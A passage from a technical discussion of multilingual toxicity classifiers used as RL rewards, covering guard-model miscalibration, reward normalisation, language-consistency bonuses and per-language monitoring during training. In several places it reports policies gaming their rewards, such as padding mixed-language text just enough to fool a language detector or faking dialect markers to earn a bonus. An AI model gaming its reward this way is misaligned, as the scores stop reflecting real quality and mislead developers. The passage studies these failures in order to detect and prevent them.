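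Uncertainty about single answers is also hard to handle, because guard models are often overconfident and their probabilities are a poor guide. Giving half the reward to answers that Qwen3Guard labels "controversial", as a precaution, could mean that Arabic abuse gets half the reward and equivalent English abuse gets none. The model seems to use that label for many Arabic prompts whose English equivalents it would call unsafe, and it may do the same with answers.

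In *CAPO*, Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025) tested a related idea in preference tuning, using a loss that depends on how confidently the policy prefers one text to another. They used 800 machine translations from English into eight languages, each paired with a human correction. The trained model favoured the better text more often than one trained with DPO in every language tested except English. This only weakly supports weighting a toxicity reward, because the loss uses the policy's confidence, not a classifier's. The formula also seems to contradict its description. It divides the preferred text's log-probability by the other's, and since both are negative, the ratio falls as the preferred text becomes more likely.

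*MPO* takes the target for weaker languages from a strong one, rather than lowering the weight of the poor signal in the weaker languages. Their speakers therefore don't depend on that signal, but the method may not help with insults that have no equivalent in the strong language.

### Adding rewards for helpfulness and language

A helpfulness score and a penalty for refusals, as in Qwen3Guard's hybrid reward, can stop a policy from refusing everything. But they don't correct errors in the toxicity scores, and the refusal detector may also be less accurate in some languages. Qwen3Guard detects refusals as well as classifying safety. If it missed refusals in Swahili, the policy could keep refusing there without the penalty it gets in English.

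The terms also need comparable scales. *Two is better than one* (2026) combined a reward between 0 and 1 with another on a much larger scale. The larger one dominated the updates by a factor of about ten, and normalising the sum reduced accuracy. The remedy was to normalise each reward within the group before adding them:

(R − mean) / (standard deviation + δ),

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For toxicity, this brings back the noise problem, since tiny differences between harmless answers would count as much as large differences in helpfulness. A larger δ could help. At 0.05, it would leave 80% of the normalised differences in a group with a standard deviation of 0.2, but only 4% in a group with one of 0.002.

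#### Staying in the user's language

Language-consistency rewards are the best-tested remedy here, although the tests involve reasoning problems rather than toxicity. In Mistral's early experiments, the model mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into six languages and added 0.1 to the reward when a language detector identified the same language in the problem, the reasoning and the answer. A correct answer in the right format earned 1.0. *Magistral* reports that the model then followed the user's language closely, with little mixing.

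Whether a bonus of this size outweighs a toxicity offset depends on how large the offset is. In the earlier example, where a German offset of 0.085 led the policy to answer 10% of German prompts in English, a bonus of 0.1 for answering in German would reduce that share to 1.5%. If the offset were 0.3, the share would rise to 53% even with the bonus. Guo and colleagues used a stricter rule and gave no reward to an answer in the wrong language.

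Other developers give language more weight. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes CURE-Med, a medical model for 13 languages whose reward gives correctness a weight of 0.65, language 0.30 and format 0.05. Even with these weights, switching languages would still increase the expected reward if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 46 percentage points.

Policies can also exploit the language detector. *Think Natively* (2025) introduced M-Thinker, which is rewarded for language consistency and for reasoning that matches the model's English reasoning. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that M-Thinker often wrote poor text full of English and Chinese words, with just enough of the target language to pass the detector. A strict detector could also fail users who code-switch, by penalising a natural Hinglish reply to a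 Hinglish prompt.

Correcting for dialect is harder still. General language detectors usually label both AAE and mainstream English as English, so a dialect correction would need its own detector. A bonus of 0.1 for AAE answers would cancel an average penalty of 0.1, but a policy might earn the bonus by adding stereotyped spellings to mainstream English sentences.

### Checks during training

A policy's style changes during training, so developers need new labels from native speakers at several points in a run. They can save effort by sampling high-scoring and low-scoring answers separately. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 10,000 answers in one language. Speakers could label all 100 and a random 200 of the rest. If 3 of those 200 are toxic, the classifier probably missed about 150 toxic answers, though the true number could be from about 30 to 430. Labeling only the flagged answers would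 reveal the classifier's false alarms but not the toxic answers it missed.

A separate judge helps between these checks, provided that it works in the languages concerned. Dong and colleagues chose their judge because the classifier from earlier work had been trained only on English. Developers also need separate results for each language. The report *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) evaluates models for Southeast Asian languages by language and by eight capabilities, including safety. A developer could run similar tests on intermediate versions and stop training in any language where the judge's ratings get worse while the reward keeps rising.

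Developers can track the share of answers in each language or dialect by running a detector on answers to a fixed set of prompts. Speakers of each dialect should read some of the answers that the detector labels as that dialect, because the policy may have learned to imitate only a few of its markers.

Finally, the classifier should stay the same throughout a run. With an open classifier, this means keeping the same model file, thresholds and, for a guard model, policy wording. With a commercial service, a developer can rescore a fixed set of texts every day and pause training if any score changes. Perspective's users could not rely on announcements because, according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw said it could not announce every update in the group where it posted them.

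A fixed version of the classifier can miss slurs and coded insults that appear after it was trained. A developer can instead update the classifier between training runs, after scoring the same labelled texts in every language with both versions and refitting the language corrections.
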